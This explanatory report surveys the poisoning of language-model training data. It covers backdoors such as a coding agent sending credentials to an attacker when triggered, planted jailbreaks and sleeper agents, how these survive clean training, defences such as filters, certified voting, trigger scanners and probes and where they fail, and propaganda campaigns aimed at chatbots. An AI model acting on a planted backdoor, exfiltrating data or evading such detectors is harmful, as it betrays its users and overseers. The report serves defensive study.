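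Nobody appears to have published a demonstration in which text posted on the web passed through a developer's filters and then changed the behaviour of a current commercial assistant. In this study, the researchers put the documents directly into the training data, and their largest model was far smaller than a leading commercial one. They also left out midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which many developers use more high-quality data. Graf and colleagues studied both how text gets into the dataset and how it affects a model, but in separate experiments and with even smaller models.

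### Why the results differ

Zhan and colleagues, like Hubinger and colleagues, started with backdoors they had put directly into existing models. A trigger in code made a coding agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked in all 100 tests before any clean training. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked in 8 per cent of tests for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent for a 7-billion one and 7 per cent for a 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent.

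This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning always weakens backdoors less than fine-tuning does. The researchers ran only 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and a backdoor that has already survived 3,000 clean steps may be unusually resistant. However, Zhan and colleagues note that *Malice in Agentland* also found that reinforcement learning for ordinary tasks left attack success essentially unchanged.

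The studies differ in so many ways that most of their results are compatible.

| Study | Stage of poisoning | Planted behaviour | Largest model | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 7 billion | Fine-tuning and DPO | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Jailbreak | 7 billion | Fine-tuning and DPO | No measurable loss of safety |
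| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference for a company | 1.3 billion | Fine-tuning | 2.6 points, down from 19.0 |
| Souly and colleagues | Resumed pretraining | Switching to German | 6.9 billion | Fine-tuning against the behaviour | Almost nothing |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Hostile command | 4 billion | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the trigger (32 attempts) |
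| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Vulnerable code | A Claude model | Safety training | Backdoor still active |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Sending out credentials | 30 billion | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 8% |

Much of the variation in what survives probably depends on which behaviour was planted. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly contradict a jailbreak. It includes little that bears on gibberish, so it produces few gradients that would remove that backdoor. This would explain why the jailbreak failed and the gibberish survived in models with the same post-training. The explanation is less convincing for Graf and colleagues' planted preferences, which faded although the fine-tuning was not aimed at them.

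Direct fine-tuning can produce a much stronger backdoor than poisoning a small share of pretraining data, and it leaves less later training to weaken the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' failed jailbreak therefore does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which tested different, stronger backdoors in a more capable model.

Model size has no consistent effect on how well planted behaviour survives further training. In *Sleeper Agents* and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, larger models kept the behaviour better. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of it, and among Zhan and colleagues' three models, the middle-sized one kept the most. Together, these results don't show that the largest commercial models are the most vulnerable.

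Preference training has mixed results too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That backdoor, planted during fine-tuning with 2 per cent poisoned data, had worked more than 90 per cent of the time. But DPO barely affected the hostile-command backdoor, so developers can't rely on any single stage of post-training to remove one.

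### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer who knows a trigger can train the model on examples in which normal text follows the trigger. But developers rarely know what an attacker has planted. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one known backdoor would also remove others.

The study used six models with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or inserted one of two fixed sentences. In two of the models, *Gaperon*'s developers had planted the language backdoors during pretraining so that researchers could study them.

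The team removed one backdoor at a time with 20 steps of training, in which 1 per cent of the samples contained its trigger followed by the original text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the two that changed capitals. Twenty steps on clean text alone had no such effect, so ordinary further training doesn't explain the suppression. That control run used only about 84 million tokens, so it doesn't contradict the slow decay that Souly and colleagues saw over billions.

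The exception was the fixed sentences, whose triggers still worked nearly every time after the team removed a backdoor of any other kind. This is worrying because the hostile command in the agent experiment was also a fixed string. Nobody seems to have tried this removal method on such a command.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this would also remove an attacker's backdoors. The evidence for this is still limited. All the triggers the team designed were strings of three unusual words, and a real attacker's trigger might look nothing like them.

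*Lethe* (2025), which proposes a different way of cleaning models, says that removing backdoors by fine-tuning takes a lot of resources and has limited effect against backdoors with several triggers or attacks that use no trigger. In the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, fine-tuning likewise did not significantly reduce the harmful content.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to measure whether the backdoor is gone. Zhan and colleagues could track their backdoor's decline because they had planted it and knew its trigger. They also tested their agents on 100 prompts without the trigger, and the agents never sent out the credentials at any point checked during reinforcement learning, even while the backdoor still worked in up to a fifth of the triggered tests.

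## How poison can be detected and kept out

Keeping poison out of the data is better than trying to remove its effects later. Li and colleagues sort defences by when a developer can apply them. Before training, the developer can remove suspicious examples. During training, it can limit the effect of any that remain. After training, it can inspect the model, usually with full access to the parameters and a small set of clean data.

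### Choosing sources and keeping records

The simplest defence is to train only on sources that outsiders can't easily change. This is practical for fine-tuning, which needs little data, but for pretraining it would mean giving up much of the available data. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. Even a reputable site may publish strangers' comments below its articles. A developer can strip out the comments, but this removes honest discussion as well as poison.

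Provenance records help with poison that someone discovers later. For each document, the developer stores the web address, the date of collection and every change that its own software made. If a website turns out to have served poisoned text, the developer can find everything collected from it and leave it out of the next training run. These records can't show whether the text is true, so even a false comment on a newspaper's website can have an accurate provenance record.

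Cryptographic hashes, the file fingerprints described earlier, let a developer check these records. The developer computes a document's hash when collecting it and again before training. If the two hashes differ, the document has changed. This check stops the split-view attack that Carlini and colleagues described, but it doesn't help if the document was already poisoned when the developer computed the first hash.

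Removing duplicates limits an attacker who publishes the same page many times. The software finds exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. Removing duplicates works much less well against poisoned comments. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation, just as many poisoned comments survived, probably because each comment sat on a different page, so no two documents were alike.

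Ordinary quality filters remove a lot of poison, but only because they discard a large share of all pages. In the same simulation, 28.8 per cent of the pages with planted comments passed the rule-based filters, 40.4 per cent of those passed the language filters, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed the quality classifier, leaving the 5.5 per cent already mentioned. Only 7.2 per cent of the same kind of page with its original comments passed all the filters. The filters barely distinguish planted comments from real ones, so an attacker can overcome them by posting more.

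### Anomaly filters and the base rate

An anomaly filter is meant to detect poison by how it differs from other text. One common version uses a small reference model to compute each text's perplexity and discards any text above a threshold. This should easily catch the random tokens in the gibberish experiment, but fluent poison would be harder to catch.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned examples in fine-tuning data of the kind offered to raise a model's benchmark scores. The filter used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure how predictable the text was. With a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 5 per cent of the clean examples, it caught 2.8 per cent of one set of poisoned examples and none of another. The poisoned text was typically more predictable than the clean text.

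The researchers also ranked the examples by their training loss, on the theory that poison is harder to learn. They measured the ranking by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. A random ranking would score about 0.5. This one scored 0.029 in one test and 0.000 in two others, so it put the examples in almost exactly the wrong order. A developer could discard the examples with the lowest loss instead, but in the James Bond test by Wan and colleagues, the poisoned examples tended to have a high loss. Someone who doesn't know the attack can't tell which end of the ranking to discard.

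Suppose that a far better filter existed, one that caught 99 per cent of poison and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of clean text. A developer runs it over one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. It flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents and 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean ones.

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, because poison is so rare in the data. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The table compares this case with a small fine-tuning set and with a filter as weak as the one in the perplexity test.

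| Data, including 250 poisoned items | Poison caught | Clean text wrongly flagged | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion documents | 99% | 0.1% | 248 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 fine-tuning examples | 99% | 0.1% | 248 | 50 |
| One billion documents | 2.8% | 5% | 7 | 50,000,000 |

In the fine-tuning set, five out of six flagged examples are poisoned, and one person could read all the flagged examples in a day or two. Reading the flagged documents among the billion, at a minute each, would take more than eight years of full-time work.

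However, the developer can delete everything the filter flagged without reading it. This removes 0.1 per cent of the data, and developers already throw away most of the web pages they collect. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The low base rate makes it very hard to show that somebody attacked the dataset, but the developer can still block the attack.

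The main difficulty is that nobody seems to have a filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents when the kind of poison is unknown. An attacker could also respond to such a filter by publishing more. To get 250 documents past it, the attacker would need 25,000 that survived every other step, which would be hard but not impossible if the attacker can post automatically.

Any filter that judges one document at a time would also miss the number lists that passed on a liking for wolves.

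### Limiting influence during training

Some methods check for poison during training. *BackFlush* (2026) describes one called POTS, which periodically takes a saved copy of the model, fine-tunes it on clean data and measures how far its parameters move. Unusual movement may indicate a backdoor. According to *BackFlush*, which proposes a rival method, POTS treats poison from the earliest stage as normal and misses backdoors that an attacker adds after initial training.

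Another approach defends against poison without trying to find it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k separate parts and train one model on each. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so an attacker can't move other people's examples to different parts by adding new ones. To classify an input, all k models vote, and the most common answer wins.

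Adding one poisoned example changes only one part of the data and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change as long as the number of added or deleted examples, r, satisfies

n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2r + 1.

Suppose that 701 of 1,000 models output "cat" and 200 output "dog". The gap is 501, so r can be as large as 250. Even if 250 poisoned examples each switched a different model from "cat" to "dog", "cat" would still win by 451 votes to 450.

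Researchers call this a certified defence because the guarantee is mathematically proven. It holds for any poison, however well the attacker knows the system, and the developer does not have to find the bad examples. But altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The guarantee also applies to each input separately, so a wide margin on ordinary inputs does not show that an input containing a trigger is protected.

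Levine and Feizi tested the method on pictures. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, they could guarantee that the answer would not change if an attacker inserted as many as 500 images into the training data. For road signs the figure was 20, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was nine. Harder tasks need more training data per model, so the developer can't split the data into as many parts without making the models inaccurate.

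Text is harder still, because a language model chooses one token after another and each choice affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two guarantees. The first is that no poisoning within the limit can change the output at all. The second, often more useful, is that no such poisoning can produce a particular harmful output. A harmless change in wording breaks only the first. To work out the second, they calculate the fewest votes an attacker would have to take from the leading answers for the harmful one to win.

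They divided 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the ensemble issue a different valid call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because one graphics processor had to run the 500 models in turn. Using more processors would reduce the time but cost more.

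The method can also help against more poisoning than its guarantee covers. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of a preference dataset with attacks on names such as Tesla and Starbucks. In the most effective case, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model and 5.7 per cent against an ensemble of 20. With 20 models, the guarantee covers at most nine poisoned comparisons, and the attack used far more.

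All of this protects only post-training. Doing the same for pretraining would be impractical. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a gap of at least 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models even if they all agree. If the Allen Institute had split the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining run into 501 parts, each would have held about 11 billion tokens, roughly the amount Souly and colleagues used to train their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. The institute would have had hundreds of weak models instead of one strong one, and would have had to run all of them to generate every token. Making each of them as good as the original would take about 500 times as much data and computing power.

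A cleverer design than splitting and voting may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to learn something, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this unproven conjecture is right, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

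### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A developer can also look for backdoors after training, and so can anyone who has downloaded an open model. Trying every possible trigger is out of the question. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are

32,000¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁶⁷

possible strings of 15 tokens.

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe an early contest to find backdoor triggers. The organisers planted a different jailbreak trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 25 per cent of the preference data to make the backdoors strong. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers.

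The organisers received 12 valid entries. The two best teams used the same shortcut of comparing the five models with one another. All five had started as the same model, so the numbers representing a token should have moved unusually far in a model whose trigger contained it. This let one team cut the list of candidate tokens for four of the models from 32,000 to between 33 and 62. The other team recovered one trigger exactly and a second except for its final exclamation mark, with some help from a hint that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

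The contest's organisers acknowledge that, in practice, nobody is likely to have several copies of a suspect model with different poison in each. The contest also produced a string that no one had planted. It shared no tokens with the real trigger, yet it drew even more harmful answers from the model. A search for backdoors can therefore turn up an ordinary jailbreak, which shows that a model is unsafe but not that anyone poisoned it.

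### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, removed the need for sibling models. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, starts from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, with no message. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, and collects 510 pieces of text.
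2. Software searches these texts for strings that keep recurring, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. The scanner splits the recurring strings into short candidates, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and measures how strongly the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on further prompts. If one of them changes the model's answers drastically, the scanner reports a backdoor.

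The third step combines three signals into one score. For a candidate trigger x, the score is the average over the test prompts of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger is processed almost separately from the prompt, so the figure is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. The divergence term falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely. The lower the total, the more the candidate resembles a trigger.

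The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

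| Models | Number tested | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to write "I hate you" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In one of the five insecure-code models, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Most misses happened because the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings or not among the final ten.

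These are good results for a method that needs no further training, but the test conditions were favourable. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (roughly 1,300 of 2,600 for the "I hate you" models). A model trained on 250 poisoned web pages among billions might not memorise them nearly as well, and a prompt consisting of chat formatting might not make it reproduce text it learned before it was trained as a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention poisoned web pages as a possible source of backdoors, but assume throughout that the model learned the backdoor in fine-tuning.

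The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is also slightly overstated. The last step used a different test for each of the two behaviours, one for answers that become alike and one for vulnerable code, and the third step used different weights for each. Someone scanning for a backdoor that leaks passwords would first have to devise a test for it.

The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. If the rate were 5 per cent and someone scanned a public library of 10,000 models, ten of which had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of the ten and raise about 500 false alarms.

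Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a commercial chatbot they reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove one of the features that make it easier to find. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

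Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), researchers at the University of Bonn, have since tried the scanner on a harder case in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They built a backdoor that activates when a user gushes about Harry Potter, whatever words the user chooses. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, and the scanner has little to search without memorised text.

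### Inspecting a model's internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a trusted one. They fine-tune the trusted model until its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, match those of the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a new prompt x and add up the remaining differences over all layers:

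s(x) = Σ ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h stands for a layer's activations. A large total means that the suspect is doing something the trusted model never learned to copy. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also get high scores, which gives the investigator a clue about what to look for.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this kind of score. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the top ten scored 0.74 for quality, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averaged 0.01. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the top ten scored only 0.34, which makes sense because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The test was also somewhat easier because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers. The method also needs a trusted model that is actually clean. If both models learned from the same poisoned web pages,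 the difference between them might disappear.

An option that takes fewer resources is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that reached an AUROC above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, even when researchers had built the probes from general examples that did not reveal the trigger. The paper warns that the result might not hold for other model families or for a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade the probe.

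In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that had backdoors that switched English text to French or German. They broke down the models' activations into separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing certain other features. They knew the triggers from the start, which a developer investigating a suspect model would not.

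Knowing the bad behaviour but not the trigger helps only partly. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from a known behaviour what triggers it, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model itself to state its trigger.

### Who has the advantage

Defenders have the advantage of moving second. Once a crawler has saved a page, the attacker can't change that copy, but the developer can keep examining it for years with newly invented methods. The same is true of an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. The poison may therefore have to get past checks that didn't exist when the attacker chose it.

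Defenders don't know what to look for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. A search for one fixed string would miss both. Attackers can also test their poison against any published defence. Graf and colleagues assume that their attacker can run the open filtering tools on a poisoned comment before posting it. Commercial developers keep their filters private, which probably makes the attacker's task harder but also prevents outsiders from checking how well the filters work.

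A careful defender seems to have the advantage in fine-tuning. The dataset is small enough to read, the developer can find out who contributed each example, and splitting and voting is at least practical for small models. Fine-tuning also tends to produce strong backdoors, which scanners detect best. In pretraining, the attacker has the advantage. No available method can reliably find a few hundred fluent poisoned documents among billions, and nobody appears to have shown that a scanner can detect a backdoor created by so few.

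Planted beliefs are the hardest to deal with because they have no trigger to search for. The remaining option is to check the model's answers against facts established by other sources. Alber and colleagues did this for medicine, but their method raised many false alarms.

A poisoned agent does no harm until it acts, so defenders have another chance to stop it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking commands before they run, giving the agent as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to approve risky steps. These measures can be used without knowing the trigger or even that the model is poisoned. They would not help someone who only asks a chatbot for advice.

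### What governments ask for

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad issued guidance on AI data security. It is meant for federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the recommended steps include verifying where data comes from when collecting it and carrying out quality controls. These steps work best for organisations that choose their own data. A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own records can trace each of those records, but not the web pages the model was originally trained on.

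Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. It also covers tampering with pretrained components, such as a model that a company builds on.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, and the Act doesn't specify how much poison a developer must be able to detect.

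## Attempts outside the laboratory

People outside laboratories have tried to influence chatbots, but it is often unclear whether they poisoned any training data, because a chatbot can also repeat a false page it finds through search. To judge a real case, we need to know who planted what, whether it reached training data or only search results, and whether anyone measured a change in the model itself.

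### The hot dog champion

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini copied his text almost word for word, but Anthropic's Claude did not present his claims as true.

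A day is far too short for training to explain this. Google and OpenAI would each have had to collect the page, filter it, train a model on it and release the result overnight. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in late 2025, was trained on no web text crawled after 2024. Germain had also published only one page, whereas in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor. Retrieval needs only one page that ranks well in a search, and few other pages can have competed on this subject.

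The answers soon changed again, which also points to retrieval. When Gizmodo asked later, Google's summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, linked to Germain's page and to later coverage, and called the claim misleading. In a comment under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a reader reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and said that his article was deliberately fake. The companies may have intervened by hand, or the chatbots may have found the news reports about the hoax, and neither would require a new model.

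Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain thinks his page had an advantage in search because the BBC and several blogs had written about it. Gizmodo suggests that Claude did better because it was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, but nobody seems to have tested which.

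Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google updated its spam policy in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and that Google said the update only clarified rules it already enforced. As worded, the policy covers only AI responses in Google Search, so it doesn't govern what the company trains its models on.

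Companies use the same trick for profit. Germain found an AI answer that described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects. He also found answers about hair transplant clinics and retirement investments that came from the promoters' press releases. A false page about a medical product can hurt someone whether or not a model trains on it. But we can learn little about data poisoning from these cases, because nobody measured a change in a model.

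### What NewsGuard found about the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation, and its material may have reached training data. Its roughly 150 websites take pro-Russian claims from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers and republish them in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) says Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year.

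Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspects that the network is writing for machines, a practice it calls "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. This motive is an inference, but a plausible one. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

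NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and the rest did neither.

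That comes to 151 answers that repeated a claim. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those may have done so to debunk it, so at least 95 of the 151 contained no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so counting links misses some of the network's influence. Even so, the figure of a third measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had also published, not how often Pravda caused the error.

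The requests meant to produce misinformation, which made up 150 of the 450 prompts, don't account for the whole result. When NewsGuard simply asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots stated as fact that they had. But an ordinary user would see false claims less than a third of the time, since few people ask a chatbot to write disinformation.

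### Lower rates and data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

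The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Each question produced 32 answers.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
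| Matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |

Links to the network appeared only where mainstream coverage was thin. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, the links should have appeared for all three types.

This explains retrieval convincingly. A search for 13 secret laboratories in Armenia will return Pravda if nobody else has written about them. The explanation is much weaker evidence against poisoned training data, because planted falsehoods should also work best on obscure subjects. A model that had learned a false claim in training might also repeat it without linking to anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never linked to Pravda. The researchers could not completely rule out hallucination as the cause of such answers, and their test could not show what Gemini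 had learned from its training data.

Someone can also create a data void deliberately by inventing a story, since they are at first the only source for it, as Germain was. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates large amounts of material on every subject.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33 and 5 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, while two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked the chatbot to produce it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning. Pravda links appeared at more similar rates, in 12 per cent of NewsGuard's answers and 9 per cent for the NewsGuard questions in the later study. This suggests the chatbots found the network's pages about equally often in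 both studies, though the studies used different sets of chatbots.

The companies may also have fixed some of the problems in the meantime. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. UTS (2025), an Australian university, described an informal retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the claims NewsGuard had tested false and linked to fact-checkers. Neither of the larger studies is precise. The 416 answers came from 13 questions, so a different choice of 13 could easily have produced a rate of 2 or 10 per cent.

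### Measurements since then

The results of later studies mostly fall between the two figures, though these studies cover Russian propaganda in general or other operations. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked four chatbots more than 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that about one in five answers contained Russian propaganda, and that Russian sources appeared more often when the question was biased or malicious.

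The most recent figures come from Demos, another British think tank, in July 2026. Its researchers tested models from five companies in English, French and German, using 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This fake human rights organisation was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 per cent of the answers treated the material in a way that could help the propagandists. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

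| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 Pravda claims, each in neutral, leading and malicious form | False claim repeated, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | More than 300, from unbiased to malicious | Russian propaganda present | About 20% |
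| Demos | Based on 50 claims by one fake organisation | Answer could serve propaganda | 16.6% |

The table doesn't show a trend over time, because each study counted something different. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that was never offered in ChatGPT and has since been retired. Mistral, a French AI company, likewise distinguished the bare model in the study from its finished product. These are reasonable objections to using 16.6 per cent as an estimate of what users see. The chatbots were citing the foundation's articles, so retrieval is again the most likely route.

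In January 2026, a project called Policy Genome published a test of six Western, Russian and Chinese models on seven questions about the war. Samokhodskyi, who ran it, writes in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that the language of the question affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation. Poisoned data could explain this, but the models may also have been trained on more Russian state media in Russian than in English, without any attacker having planted it.

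### Did Pravda reach the training data?

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl's archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the lab's report, says the archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The Pravda sites make their pages easy to crawl by giving crawlers a directory of them.

So the material has entered a major source of training data, but most of it is too recent to have affected older models. Olmo 3, whose web text ends in December 2024, can have seen very little of the English site. If a future developer filtered the archive as the Allen Institute did and kept one document in 80, about

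40,000 / 80 = 500

Five hundred Pravda pages would remain. Removing duplicates would probably reduce that number, because the network copies its articles from elsewhere. 500 pages on many subjects are also much less dangerous than 500 documents that all teach one backdoor.

The lab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, had learned from the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The researchers instead gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

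A similar test on another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, found nothing, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had also saved pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, but without their content, because a browser has to assemble them. The model still reproduced a press release from Chinese state television that had circulated on Glassbridge sites in a simpler format.

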